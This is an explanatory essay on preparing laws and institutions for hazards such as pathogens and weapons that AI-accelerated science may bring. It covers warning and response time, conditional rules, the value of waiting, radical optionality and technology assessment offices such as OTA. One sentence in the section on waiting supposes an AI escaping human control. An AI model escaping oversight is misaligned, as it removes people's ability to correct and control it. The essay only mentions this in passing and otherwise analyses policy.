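# Preparing Governance Before AI-Accelerated Science Arrives

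## Why rules might have to be written before the technology exists

An *advance rule* is a binding rule adopted for a technology or hazard before it exists, or before anyone uses it. Governments usually respond later, over the years after a product or weapon has appeared and has harmed people or nearly done so. One reason to want advance rules is the prospect of *AI-accelerated science*, research in which AI systems do enough of the work to make discovery much faster than before. The dangers at issue lie mostly outside AI and include new pathogens, toxic chemicals, weapons, and materials that copy themselves. If researchers could achieve in a few years what would otherwise have taken decades, a legislature that began work when it saw the danger might finish only after the damage was done.

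### AI in research in late 2026

AI already does part of the work in many fields, but seldom all of it. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) distinguishes assistants, which help with single tasks under close human direction, from agentic systems, which plan and carry out long stretches of computational research. The software in a self-driving laboratory also runs physical experiments and uses each result to choose the next one. King thinks machines can now do each component of science and that the remaining problem is joining them.

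Progress has been fastest in computational work. The former physicist Matt von Hippel publicly challenged AI companies to complete a calculation in his old subfield that seemed out of reach because it required so much labour. Anthropic's Claude met the challenge a month later, as von Hippel recounts in *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (2026). In biology, an internal Anthropic model took just under four weeks to rewrite more than 30 of the open-source programs that scientists use to predict and design large biological molecules. The programs now run about four times faster on average, according to Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026). Their predictions still need laboratory testing, and the company also announced a design competition that includes laboratory tests for more than 5,000 proteins.

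The most useful evidence on ordinary research is *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a September 2026 survey of 637 scientists. It found that these scientists save nearly seven hours a week with AI and put most of that time back into research. But about 44 percent said that their main bottleneck had moved downstream over the past two years, towards stages such as physical experiments and data collection, and 41 percent had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, quotes Codreanu as saying that 46 percent of those who save time spend more than a quarter of it verifying the AI's output. The team recruited through online panels, so heavy users of AI may be over-represented.

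Codreanu explains that fields differ because a mathematician can check a proof against formal rules, whereas a biologist has to build a predicted protein and test it in a living system. Most of the hazards that worry governments also require laboratory work, because someone has to grow the pathogen or synthesise the chemical before it can hurt anybody. Slow laboratory work therefore delays dangerous discoveries as well as useful ones, though it may delay the dangerous ones less, since a weapon needs no clinical trial.

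### The century-in-a-decade estimate

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, Forethought researchers MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that advanced AI will probably drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade.

MacAskill and Moorhouse put the growth of human research effort at about 4 percent a year. The cost of running an AI model of given ability falls roughly tenfold each year, while the hardware available for running models grows about 2.5-fold. Together, these trends let the working population of AI systems grow 25-fold a year, or by 2,400 percent, which is some 600 times the human rate. This growth matters little while AI contributes little to research. But once AI systems collectively do about as much of the thinking in research as people do, a point they call parity, total effort starts to grow at something like the AI rate. MacAskill and Moorhouse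 think parity is likely within two decades and possible well within one.

The model includes two kinds of diminishing returns to research effort. Each further advance in a field tends to take more work than the last ("fishing out"), and researchers who work in parallel get in each other's way ("stepping on toes"). With these effects, a century of progress in a decade requires total research effort to grow about 600-fold over the ten years, or close to one doubling a year. In the conservative scenario, a lack of electrical power has stopped AI training runs from getting any larger and AI does not speed up its own improvement, but research effort still multiplies by five each year. Over a decade it grows about ten-million-fold, which is enough in the model for more than three hundred years of progress.

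This result assumes that AI reaches parity, that the trends in efficiency and hardware do not collapse afterwards, and that a significant fraction of AI labour goes into research. The most doubtful assumption is that thinking can substitute for the other things research needs. Experiments take time, some can only run one after another, and extra thinking adds less and less if laboratories and pilot plants do not grow.

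MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that this would slow progress, so they raise the required growth in effort tenfold, to 10,000-fold. Even the conservative figure of ten million is a thousand times larger than that. But the tenfold allowance is a guess, supported by arguments rather than measurements. They argue that abundant AI labour would let researchers design far better experiments, learn more from old data, and replace some tests with simulations. Investors would also have good reason to pay for more laboratories and, later, for robots to run them.

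They also point out that overall progress is an average, so a century's worth could come from mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy fields even if medicine stood still. With this reply they concede a good deal about pathogens and chemicals, because the estimate could prove correct even if those physical hazards arrived hardly any sooner.

Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026), by Johannes Hermle, Ben Jones, Lukas Althoff and colleagues, classified about 207,000 research sessions with Claude and then modelled several scenarios. According to a Korean summary of the study, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), research output in statistics and computer science roughly doubles with present capabilities, and rises by at most 15 to 16 times if AI takes over every step that is not physical. The study presents these figures as scenarios, not forecasts. The upper figure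 would exceed the tenfold pace needed to fit a century of progress into a decade, but it applies to two fields with very little laboratory work. Scientists hardly used Claude for the tasks to which it was least suited, which include most physical work.

Governments cannot dismiss the possibility that all of science will move ten times faster, but it is a weak basis for a timetable. A large speed-up in design, followed by a smaller one in laboratory work, fits the present evidence better.

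### Warning time and response time

Whether a speed-up matters for law depends on two intervals. *Warning time* is the time between the first usable sign of a hazard and serious harm. *Response time* is how long a government needs, after noticing a hazard, to put an enforced measure in place.

Suppose a published result shows for the first time that some dangerous organism is feasible. At today's pace, it would take four years of design work and six years of laboratory work and production before the organism could cause serious harm. Suppose also that the government notices at once and needs four years to draft and pass a law, write the detailed regulations and train inspectors. These numbers are invented to illustrate how the two intervals relate.

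| Pace of research | Design | Laboratory and production | Warning time | Response time | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As today | 4 years | 6 years | 10 years | 4 years | +6 years |
| Design 10 times faster | 0.4 | 6 | 6.4 | 4 | +2.4 |
| Design 10 times faster, laboratory 2 times | 0.4 | 3 | 3.4 | 4 | −0.6 |
| Everything 10 times faster | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 | 4 | −3 |

If laboratories keep their present speed, even a tenfold gain in design leaves the government more than two years to spare. If laboratories also double their speed, the harm comes before the law. Writing the rule in advance shortens the government's response. Once the legislature has passed the law and the agency has trained its inspectors, the government only has to decide to apply the rule and complete perhaps six months of work. That would be soon enough even if everything moved ten times faster.

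Response time stays the same in each case because it depends little on the pace of research. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, the US Food and Drug Administration held its key advisory meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, even though officials were trying to hurry. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that one cause may have been a requirement to publish notice of such meetings at least 15 days ahead. Governments can shorten a notice period, and AI may speed up drafting and analysis. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI advice to help significantly, but they also expect the speed of human thought and institutional calendars to keep limiting how quickly people can decide well.

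### What can wait for better AI

There is a reasonable argument for doing nothing yet. If AI is going to become far more capable than people, it could also design better rules, and whatever officials prepare now will look trivial by comparison. If such an AI escapes human control, rules about pathogens won't matter. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept part of this argument. If AI will soon search for drug candidates much faster than people can, someone who does it by hand today affects only the short period before that AI arrives.

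They then explain when waiting is a mistake. Some challenges arrive before there is AI able to manage them. They think highly destructive technologies could be among these. An AI system that can help design a pathogen may be far from able to organise the defence against it.

In other areas, the opportunity to set rules closes before the problem arrives. States are now settling norms on autonomous weapons that may influence how large a drone army anyone builds later. The last major agreement on outer space has stood effectively unchanged for nearly sixty years, so any replacement could still be in force when its rules matter far more.

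Time lags are a separate difficulty. Treaties and new institutions take years to negotiate, officials take years to learn a subject, and terms of office last for years regardless of the pace of research.

The remaining condition concerns bargains that are possible only while nobody knows who will hold power. One proposed example is a promise between the United States and China that whichever develops superintelligence first, meaning AI far beyond human ability, will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Before either succeeds, each may well prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of power and resources to a 20 percent chance of getting everything. Once one side has won, it no longer has this reason to share.

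Of the arguments for writing rules in advance, the one from time lags seems the strongest. The swamping objection is strong against early analysis and drafting, which are cognitive work that a later AI might quickly redo. It is much weaker against a vote in parliament, a ratified treaty or a trained inspectorate, because these depend on people agreeing and being in place. Time lags do not justify preparing early for everything. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves see limited value in preparing early for nanotechnology, since they expect it late in the acceleration, and would settle for having a few people build up expertise. Even where preparation cannot wait, it is unclear whether governments should pass detailed rules now or build their ability to act.

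### Anticipatory governance

The idea of preparing for technologies in advance is older than the concern about AI. In the early 1980s, David Collingridge argued that a technology's effects are hard to foresee until it is widely used, and that by then it is hard to control. This is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Later writers added the "pacing problem", in which laws tend to fall behind innovation because they take years to enact.

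*Anticipatory governance* developed in response to both. It means building a society's ability to foresee, discuss and steer a technology while it can still be steered. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) traces it to the field of responsible innovation and to a 2014 definition by the political scientist David Guston, which centred on institutions' capacity to manage emerging technologies while intervention can still work. Practitioners scan for early signs, write scenarios and consult widely so that a government has thought about several outcomes before one of them arrives, but they do not claim to predict the future.

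The idea reached intergovernmental policy in 2024, when science ministers of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, welcomed a framework on the subject. As set out in the OECD's *Framework for Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies*, it has five elements:

- building values into innovation from the start
- foresight and technology assessment
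- involving the public and other affected groups
- regulation that can adapt
- international cooperation on science and norms

The OECD has since based a neurotechnology toolkit on the elements. It has also worked with the World Health Organization to develop a tool for assessing new health technologies. The OECD's *Anticipatory governance of emerging technologies* describes both.

All of this is non-binding guidance. It also works most easily for technologies that already have a name and a community of experts to consult, and an undiscovered hazard has neither. Ojanen and colleagues describe the use of foresight in technology policy as still piecemeal. They also questioned 29 European specialists about AI law, who broadly agreed that whether a law lasts depends more on implementation and enforcement than on its technical details or scope. The panel was small and covered a single subject,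 but its view is a reason to measure response time until a rule is enforced, not just until it is voted through.

### The parts of an advance regime

An advance rule needs people and powers behind it, and the whole arrangement can be taken apart into five pieces.

Somebody has to watch. This is the business of *technology assessment*, the organised study of a technology's likely effects, done to inform lawmakers.

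A legislature can adopt a *conditional rule* now that takes effect only if a stated condition is met. The rule's *trigger* consists of an indicator, a threshold and someone who certifies that the indicator has crossed the threshold. MacAskill and Moorhouse offer two examples: declaring that the period of very rapid AI progress has begun once AI has automated half the labour of machine-learning researchers, and bringing limits on space resources into force once the space economy reaches 1 percent of the size of the Earth's. Both examples include an indicator and a threshold but don't name anyone to certify the crossing, and the share of researchers' labour that AI has automated would be hard to measure.

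Lawmakers must also decide what the rule covers. They can name a technology or a *hazard class*, a group of dangers defined by what they do (spread, poison, self-replicate) rather than by the technology behind them.

Someone must also have the authority to act, usually through *delegated power*, which lets an executive body make rules or orders. The arrangement needs an end date or at least a scheduled review. A *sunset clause* ends a law or power on a set date unless the legislature renews it, while a *review clause* requires re-examination at set times but leaves the law in force. If a legislature keeps the scope wide because it cannot tell which technology will come first, it has more reason to set strict limits on who may act and for how long.

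## Whether to legislate now, wait, or build the ability to act

A government that expects AI-accelerated science to produce new hazards can pass a rule now or wait until it knows more. It can also hire staff, gather information and establish legal powers so that it can act faster later. The best choice depends mostly on how much warning the government will get and how well lawmakers can describe the hazard beforehand.

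### The value of waiting

Some economists treat a law as an investment. A legislature spends time and political effort on it now, hopes for benefits later, and cannot recover the effort if the law proves useless. An investor who could build a factory this year or next considers which year is better as well as whether the factory would be profitable. Similarly, a law whose expected benefits exceed its costs may still be worth postponing, because a delay could reveal that nobody needs it or that it should take another form. The *value of waiting* is what the legislature gains by keeping this choice open. Lawmakers have to weigh it against the harm that occurs in the meantime.

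Fagan and Khan's *Optimal Legal Moments and Stabilization Rules* summarises a 2004 model by Parisi and colleagues of when to legislate. In the model, delay makes sense to the extent that resources spent on lawmaking cannot be recovered, the situation is becoming clearer, and the rule would do little good at first but be worth more later. A rule about a pathogen that nobody can yet make fits this description quite well. Faster research weakens the case for delay, because it leaves less time for learning and the rule could go from useless to urgent within a year or two.

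Irreversible harm is a reason to act sooner. *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) gives an example in which a $2 billion policy would end emissions of a pollutant that does an expected $20 of damage per ton each year. Adopting the policy now is worth $0.5 billion more than never adopting it. But in ten years the government will learn whether the true figure is $10 or $30, which are equally likely, and it could wait and adopt the policy only if the figure is $30. Waiting saves an expected $1.330 billion in policy costs and allows $1.243 billion of extra damage, so it is slightly better than acting now. If the pollutant decays at 1 percent a year instead of 2 percent, the damage lasts longer. The extra damage from waiting then rises to $1.492 billion, which exceeds the savings, so the government should act now.

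Greater uncertainty strengthens the case for waiting in this model. If the possible figures are $0 and $40, the average stays at $20, but waiting is then better by about half a billion dollars. The government will still adopt the policy after ten years if the news is bad, so the benefit of delay comes from the good outcome, in which it avoids wasting $2 billion. This reasoning holds only if the pollution builds up slowly enough for a decision in ten years to be useful. A contagious pathogen could do most of its damage before the government decides again, and uncertainty about its severity would then be a much weaker reason to wait.

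Fagan and Khan's own model adds the behaviour of the people the law protects. Lawmakers announce when a preventive measure will take effect, and citizens then decide how much to spend on their own precautions. The later the date, the less they spend, because the crisis may come before the measure takes effect. The best date is therefore earlier than it would be if citizens' precautions did not depend on it. But a sea wall built too early may end up in the wrong place or at the wrong height. Laboratories might behave like these citizens, since they have more reason to buy screening equipment for a rule due in two years than for one due in twenty.

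A legislature also gains more by waiting when the rule is more precise, according to *Real Options Theory for Law Makers* (Obidzinski and Deffains, 2006). A legislature that has to act early can therefore reduce the risk by writing the rule in less detail.

### The three options in numbers

To compare the options using invented numbers, suppose a hazard has a one in ten chance of being real. If it is real, it does 1,000 units of harm each year it is active without an effective rule in force. The government's response time is four years and its warning time is one, so if it waits, a real hazard does harm for three years before an effective rule is in force.

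A rule written now costs 50 and has a 0.6 probability of missing the real hazard, in which case the government has to start again when the hazard appears. Building the capacity to act costs 20 and cuts response time to 1.5 years. The right-hand column of the table assumes instead that there is no warning and that the probability of a miss is only 0.1.

| Option | Warning 1 year, chance of a miss 0.6 | No warning, chance of a miss 0.1 |
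|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.1 × 1,000 × 3 = 300 | 0.1 × 1,000 × 4 = 400 |
| Write the rule now | 50 + 0.6 × 300 = 230 | 50 + 0.1 × 400 = 90 |
| Build capacity | 20 + 0.1 × 1,000 × 0.5 = 70 | 20 + 0.1 × 1,000 × 1.5 = 170 |
| Rule and capacity together | 70 + 0.6 × 50 = 100 | 70 + 0.1 × 150 = 85 |

Capacity is much cheaper than an early rule in the first case and nearly twice as expensive in the second. Neither change alone makes the rule cheaper. With no warning but a 0.6 chance of a miss, the rule costs 290 and capacity 170. With a year's warning and a 0.1 chance of a miss, the rule costs 80 and capacity 70. An early rule is therefore the better choice when lawmakers can describe the hazard well and also expect almost no warning. A known pathogen that somebody could release without warning meets both conditions, but a self-replicating material that nobody has yet designed probably fails the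 first.

Waiting is the cheapest choice only if warning time exceeds 3.8 years. Warnings that long may be common at today's pace of research, but a general acceleration would shorten them below that threshold.

### The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) cites an American law on home taping as an early rule that missed its target. In 1987 Sony introduced digital audio tape, which let people copy a recording repeatedly without losing quality. Record companies feared that perfect copies would replace sales. Congress eventually passed a compromise that the music and electronics industries had negotiated. Manufacturers had to pay a royalty of 2 percent on digital recorders and 3 percent on blank media, and to build in a system that blocked copies of copies. In return, copyright owners could no longer sue consumers for private copying.

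The Act covered devices whose recording function was designed or marketed mainly for copying music. It did not cover ordinary computers, which consumers came to prefer. Royalties fell from about $518,000 in 1993 to $371,000 by 1996, according to Hull's *The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992* (2002). In 1998 the record industry sued the maker of the Rio, an early portable MP3 player. The appeals court ruled that the Act did not apply, because the Rio copied its files from computer hard drives. It remarked that Congress seemed to have "expressly designed" the Act to create this loophole. Royalties then rose to $5.4 million in 2000 as home CD recorders became cheaper, and Hull predicted a revival. According to Authors Alliance's *I Made You a Mixtape (Secs. 1001–1010)* (2026), the revival did not last, and the royalty fund had paid out all its money by 2015.

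Winter and Bullock treat the episode as a failure of prediction, while Authors Alliance attributes it to Congress's failure to consult experts. Any technologist in 1992 could have explained that digital music is data, which any machine that processes data can copy. Digital tape recorders had also been on sale in the United States since 1990, so the Act came after the technology was invented, though before its mass use. The episode is therefore weak evidence that nobody can write a good rule in advance. It more strongly supports the conclusions that a rule tied to one kind of device is easy to get round and that Congress needed better advice. Expert staff can shorten the response time and also make such mistakes less likely, a benefit that the numerical example leaves out.

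### The case against early law

In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026), a law professor at the University of Nebraska, argues that the legal response to a new technology is usually a greater danger than the technology itself. He describes a cycle of wonder, fear and legislation that has followed inventions from the printing press and the elevator to video games. He argues that lawmakers who act early lack the knowledge that detailed rules require, because it is scattered and changing. Large established companies are the best organised to influence the drafting, so the rules tend to protect them against newcomers. Revising a rule is then so slow and legally risky that agencies leave outdated ones in place. Dickinson would rely on law that already applies to everyone, such as negligence, contract, fraud and criminal law, and would keep legal change "rare, modest, and general".

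A jurisdiction's mistakes can also spread beyond its borders. In *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, Dickinson and Frazier (2025) cite a California rule on the flammability of furniture fabric that became in effect a national standard. The rule helped spread flame-retardant chemicals whose harm to health became clear only later. Dickinson and Frazier prefer courts partly because a lawsuit reveals facts about an actual failure that no legislature could have had beforehand.

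General law is already in force, so it can address the harms it covers without a new statute. But much of it applies after somebody has been hurt. A damages claim needs victims who can identify the responsible party and a defendant with enough money to pay them, and no laboratory could compensate the world for a pandemic. Dickinson's historical examples are good evidence that alarms are often false and that early rules often miss their target. They are less useful for judging hazards that could kill millions, because most involve technologies that never threatened harm on that scale.

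Dickinson and Frazier treat the common law as the baseline but accept temporary, narrowly targeted statutes where new systemic risks emerge. This is a large concession for pathogens and weapons, where the most worrying cases are new systemic risks.

### Precaution and revision

Supporters of the *precautionary principle* worry more about acting too late. Its strictest form forbids any activity that might endanger the public until whoever proposes it proves it safe. Winter and Bullock reject this version because it ignores the harm that regulation can do. They are more sympathetic to the European Union's version, which weighs the costs of regulating against the costs of not regulating. Another version applies only to catastrophes, and holds that even a very small chance of an effectively infinite loss, such as the extinction of all life, outweighs a probable but finite benefit.

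They reply to the catastrophe argument that restrictions in democracies would leave the research to continue in authoritarian states, and that advanced AI might itself prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. The loss of such benefits is a strong objection to a ban on AI research but a much weaker one to a narrow ban, because a country gives up far less by forbidding experiments to make one family of viruses more contagious. Research abroad remains a problem, although a domestic ban would still reduce the risk of a domestic accident.

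There is also a political argument for early restrictions. In *Regulation of Emerging Risk*, Wansley (2016) asks why American agencies had not regulated fracking, e-cigarettes or autonomous vehicles. Agencies postpone rules because they need a lot of information to justify them. Meanwhile, the industry consolidates and gains political allies, so it can block a rule by the time the evidence is ready. Wansley would let agencies impose a moratorium while they organise experiments to learn about the risk. This is a serious objection to waiting when the hazard comes from a profitable product, but it matters less for a weapon that nobody sells openly.

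High stakes alone do not settle the choice between a rule and capacity. If the yearly loss in the first case of the example rises from 1,000 to 10,000 units, the rule costs 1,850 and capacity costs 520, because the rule still misses too often. At that loss, having both is worthwhile, since the combined cost is 370. With these numbers, the combination costs least once the yearly loss passes 2,500. Precaution is therefore a better argument for adding a rule to capacity than for choosing a rule in place of capacity.

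A government can also legislate early and plan to revise. Jonathan Wiener's *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) identifies four features that often make emerging technologies difficult to regulate:

- little information at the start
- repeated change over time
- a possibility of extreme harms or benefits
- reactions to the regulation itself, such as circumvention or political backlash

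Wiener recommends *adaptive regulation* as the default, meaning rules that regulators revisit and update as they learn. This mainly addresses the lack of information and the repeated change. For extreme outcomes, he recommends first specifying them and then using scenarios to plan for them. Because people may evade a rule, he would have governments prepare to cope with harm as well as prevent it.

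The taping law shows why it matters how people react to a rule, since consumers could avoid the royalty by buying a computer and cheaper data discs. Hull complained that the Act had tied copyright owners' rewards to the economics of the early 1990s, and wanted a way to adjust the rates. Regular revision might have helped. It is less useful against a hazard that is catastrophic the first time it occurs, which is a good reason for Wiener to treat extreme risks separately. Revision also requires people who notice that a rule has stopped working and have the authority to change it, so adaptive regulation needs much of the capacity that governments would build if they chose only to prepare.

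### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock designed their proposal for AI, but its logic applies more widely. They argue that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now and spend whatever it takes to be able to regulate well later. They start from four assumptions. First, AI could bring a change as great as the Industrial Revolution within ten years. Second, nobody knows what its capabilities, benefits and risks will be, or which policies would suit them. Third, a technology so important to national security will inevitably require some government oversight. Fourth, the necessary institutions take years to build, so a government that waits for proof will start too late. The third assumption is easier to accept for new pathogens and weapons than for AI, because few people would leave pathogens or weapons entirely to the market.

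Winter and Bullock object to anticipatory governance because governments have been very bad at predicting technology and find it difficult to change course after choosing a regulatory system. This is a fair objection to detailed advance rules, but it is much weaker against the OECD's version, which does not depend on accurate forecasts. Winter and Bullock also accept that some anticipation is unavoidable.

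The measures Winter and Bullock recommend mostly concern information and people. AI companies would report to the government and publish the less sensitive material, with auditors to check them. The law would protect employees who disclose a serious danger even if nobody has broken a rule. Governments would test AI models, share findings with allies, set security standards against theft, and hire more experts than their present work requires. Winter and Bullock suggest a reserve corps of private-sector specialists for emergencies. They also oppose sweeping federal bans on state AI laws before a federal policy exists.

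One proposal is to leave important definitions to agencies, which can update them faster than a legislature can. SB 1047, a California bill that was vetoed, would have applied only to AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model from a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million.

In biology, comparable measures might include reports of risky experiments, protection for laboratory staff who raise concerns, and virologists who already work for the government. This kind of preparation also applies beyond AI. Marchant and Stevens (2017) recommended resilience measures for emerging technologies whose risks nobody can predict, including decision procedures that help governments detect problems early.

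### What capacity costs

Winter and Bullock say that their measures would place only negligible burdens on AI companies. But they would accept almost any amount of public spending or political effort, even for a measure that has a 95 percent chance of achieving nothing.

The claim about companies is plausible for the simplest duties. Under a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed, about five AI companies would each have had to send an email every few months. Far more universities, hospitals and companies do dangerous biology, and many of them have small budgets. Even a duty to provide information can be expensive. Dickinson and Frazier note that an environmental impact statement, which American law requires for many projects, may cost between $250,000 and $2 million, while there is little information on whether the benefits justify the expense. Winter and Bullock concede that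 audits would be more burdensome than reports.

Their argument for almost unlimited spending applies equally to every hazard with a small chance of enormous harm, so a government cannot use it to decide how to divide its budget among them. Expertise is even harder to divide than money, because a specialist who joins one agency is not available to another, and Winter and Bullock report that private AI salaries can exceed government pay by orders of magnitude.

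Capacity can still be worth having when it is expensive. In the first case of the example, its price could rise from 20 to 180 before an early rule became the better choice. Whether capacity shortens the response matters more than its price. Staff and information help an agency notice a hazard and draft a rule, but they do not give it the power to put the rule into force. If the agency still needs a new statute, it depends on a Congress that, by Winter and Bullock's count, passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. If capacity cut response time from four years to three instead of 1.5, its total cost in the first case would be 220, only slightly less than the 230 for an early rule.

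### Deciding when to use it

The obvious remedy is to give the agency legal powers in advance, but Winter and Bullock take seriously the objection that officials who have such powers may start to see reasons to use them. They reply that elected politicians should supervise the agencies, and that most of their measures are hard to abuse because they involve little coercion. They deliberately left out a large expansion of emergency powers, which makes the proposal safer but means the government may still have to pass a law during an emergency.

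Even an agency with enough power has to decide when to use it. Bullock (2026), in a shorter version of the argument, says he cannot promise that everyone will agree on when AI has become dangerous enough to regulate. One reader commented on the article that this decision is the harder problem. Time spent disagreeing adds to the response time. In the first case of the example, capacity loses all its advantage over an early rule if officials spend an extra 1.6 years arguing before they act. Companies that stand to lose from regulation would have a strong reason to prolong the argument.

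A legislature can settle part of the question in advance with a conditional rule, which Winter and Bullock include among their flexible tools. But lawmakers would then have to decide beforehand what evidence should be enough to trigger the rule, which requires some of the forecasting they had hoped to avoid by building capacity.

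## Standing bodies that assess new technologies

Legislatures that want this kind of forecasting have usually turned to technology assessment, and a few parliaments have permanent offices for it. These offices are the obvious candidates to watch for new hazards, but they have mostly advised on technologies that legislators had already heard of.

### How an assessment office works

The best-known example is the US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which Congress created in 1972 to get early notice of the good and bad effects of technology. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, a study usually began with a request from the chair of a congressional committee, who could also ask on behalf of the committee's minority. OTA's governing board could also order a study, as could OTA's director after consulting the board. The board's voting members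 were six senators and six representatives, half from each party.

OTA's second director, Russell Peterson, tried to set his own broad agenda, and the board resented it. According to the encyclopedia article *Office of Technology Assessment*, Peterson lasted barely a year, and his successor, John Gibbons, went back to answering committees' requests. This kept Congress happier, but committees tend to ask about matters already before them, so an office that only answers requests will seldom study a hazard that nobody in the legislature has noticed.

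Once the board had approved a topic, OTA's staff worked out the questions with contractors and a panel of outside advisers. Federal agencies had to supply any information OTA requested. The staff then gathered evidence, sent drafts to reviewers and wrote a report that compared policy options without recommending one. Legislators could use the report in hearings, draft a bill from it or ignore it. An assessment could also supply the evidence that activates a conditional rule.

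### What OTA achieved and why Congress closed it

Congress gave the Office of Technology Assessment $2 million for 1974 and $21.3 million for 1995. From 1985 it capped the office's staff at 143, though contractors did much of the work. The office produced about 750 publications in all, from full assessments to workshop proceedings.

In 1983 the US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) reviewed the research on lie detectors and found little scientific support for using them to screen employees. Congress drew on the review when it passed the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988, which bars most private employers from this kind of screening. OTA had plenty of studies to examine because lie detectors had been in use for decades, but the law still came five years after the review.

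OTA had less influence on missile defence, where the technology did not yet exist. In 1984 it published the physicist Ashton Carter's study of President Reagan's plan for a shield against ballistic missiles. Carter concluded that a near-perfect shield was too remote a prospect to base policy on. Experts from the missile defence programme and Los Alamos National Laboratory questioned the study's technical accuracy. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused OTA of political bias and of disclosing sensitive information. Gibbons asked three analysts to review the study, and they advised him not to withdraw it. Congress kept funding the programme, which ended in 1993 without producing the shield. Carter's judgement has held up well, but critics were still citing the study as proof of bias years later, according to the Congressional Research Service.

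Republicans won control of Congress in the 1994 elections and closed OTA in September 1995. They wanted a smaller government and argued that other congressional agencies could do the same work. The office replied in its closing statement, *The OTA Legacy*, that those agencies mainly evaluated existing programmes or supplied quick information, while OTA provided deeper technical analysis. Critics also complained that OTA was too slow, which was harder to answer. A report could take 18 months or more, and a former chairman of the House science committee said that too many arrived well after Congress had decided. Much of the delay came from the thorough research and outside review that also made the reports credible.

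Congress never repealed the law that created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), so it could reopen the office by funding it. The House voted $6 million for this in 2019, but the final budget left the money out.

### The successors

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, gradually took over part of the work of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). It published a pilot assessment in 2002 and set up a dedicated team in 2019, with 49 staff and plans for up to 140. By March 2025 the team had published 32 technology assessments and 53 two-page explainers, according to GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025). It also gave Congress more than 90 technical consultations in 2024. Its assessments, like OTA's, offer policy options. GAO has asked for $860 million for 2027 to fund the whole agency, which would have about a tenth fewer staff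 than in late 2024.

Two European offices have lasted longer than OTA did. The German parliament's office dates from 1990. A research institute in Karlsruhe runs it under contract, and the parliament's research committee chooses the topics and approves the reports. Its full studies resemble OTA's and can take as long. Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, founded in 1989, is best known for four-page briefings, which its staff write after interviewing specialists and then send out for review. The briefings take much less time to produce but have little room for detailed policy analysis.

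Such offices mostly study technologies that already have a name. *Horizon scanning* is the search for developments that have not yet reached the political agenda. In 2019 the National Academy of Public Administration, which advises American governments, studied Congress's need for scientific advice. It described a horizon scan as a report of 20 to 60 pages on which issues might arise and when. The Congressional Research Service notes that the academy found no agency that expressly took responsibility for preparing such reports for Congress, although GAO had done some scanning. The academy recommended giving the job to a new congressional science adviser.

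### How accurate long-range forecasts have been

Horizon scans involve forecasting, and technology forecasts have a mixed record. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared Americans' predictions with what happened and found that fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. General technical expertise improved accuracy only slightly, if at all, and expertise in the subject made no difference.

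Wise also found that people predicted the effects of technologies less accurately than the technologies themselves. For example, the chemist Svante Arrhenius worked out more than a century ago how carbon dioxide warms the Earth, and scientists still use his equation. But a review of past foresight by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) found that he greatly underestimated how fast people would burn fossil fuels and expected the warming to benefit humanity. This is discouraging for lawmakers, who regulate a technology because of its effects.

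Later researchers calculated how often technology forecasts had been right. Albright (*What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, 2002) had a panel grade 100 innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had expected by 2000. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, 2013) and Mullins (*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, 2018) checked larger collections of forecasts against the historical record. Kott and Perconti (*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, 2018) asked ten army scientists to grade 1990s forecasts of the weapons and equipment of 2020.

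| Study | Forecasts | Years ahead | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 | up to 33 | under 50% |
| Fye and colleagues | about 300 | 1–10 | 38–39% |
| | | 11 or more | 14% |
| Mullins | 435 | 10 or more | 35% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 | 20–30 | 76% |

The figures differ partly because the researchers used different standards. Fye and Mullins both counted a forecast as correct only if it missed the actual date by no more than 30 percent of the forecast period, so a ten-year forecast could be off by three years and a thirty-year forecast by nine. That wider margin may help explain why Mullins found almost the same success rate at every forecast length, although Fye and colleagues used the same rule and found a steep decline. Kott and Perconti were more lenient, counting a technology if it existed anywhere in the developed world by 2020, even as a tested prototype, and giving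 partial credit.

The 76 percent figure is still the most encouraging result, but it is of little use for judging forecasts of the hazards at issue here. Kott and Perconti left out nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Within their sample, forecasts about sensors, computing and communications scored 0.87 on average, while those about weapons, vehicles and other physical equipment scored 0.65. Albright found that about 80 percent of forecasts about computers and communications were correct, compared with less than half in other fields. He suggested that computing was easier to forecast because its costs and capabilities were already following steady trends in 1967. Mullins likewise found that forecasts based on numerical trends succeeded 48 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent for those based on expert opinion, though nearly all the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 study.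 Forecasters cannot use trends to predict an undiscovered pathogen because there is no earlier data on it.

These studies also cover only the predictions forecasters made, not the technologies they missed. Kott and Perconti acknowledge that missing a technology is just as serious as making a false prediction. For an office that watches for new hazards, a miss is usually worse, because an overlooked pathogen may kill people while a false alarm wastes money.

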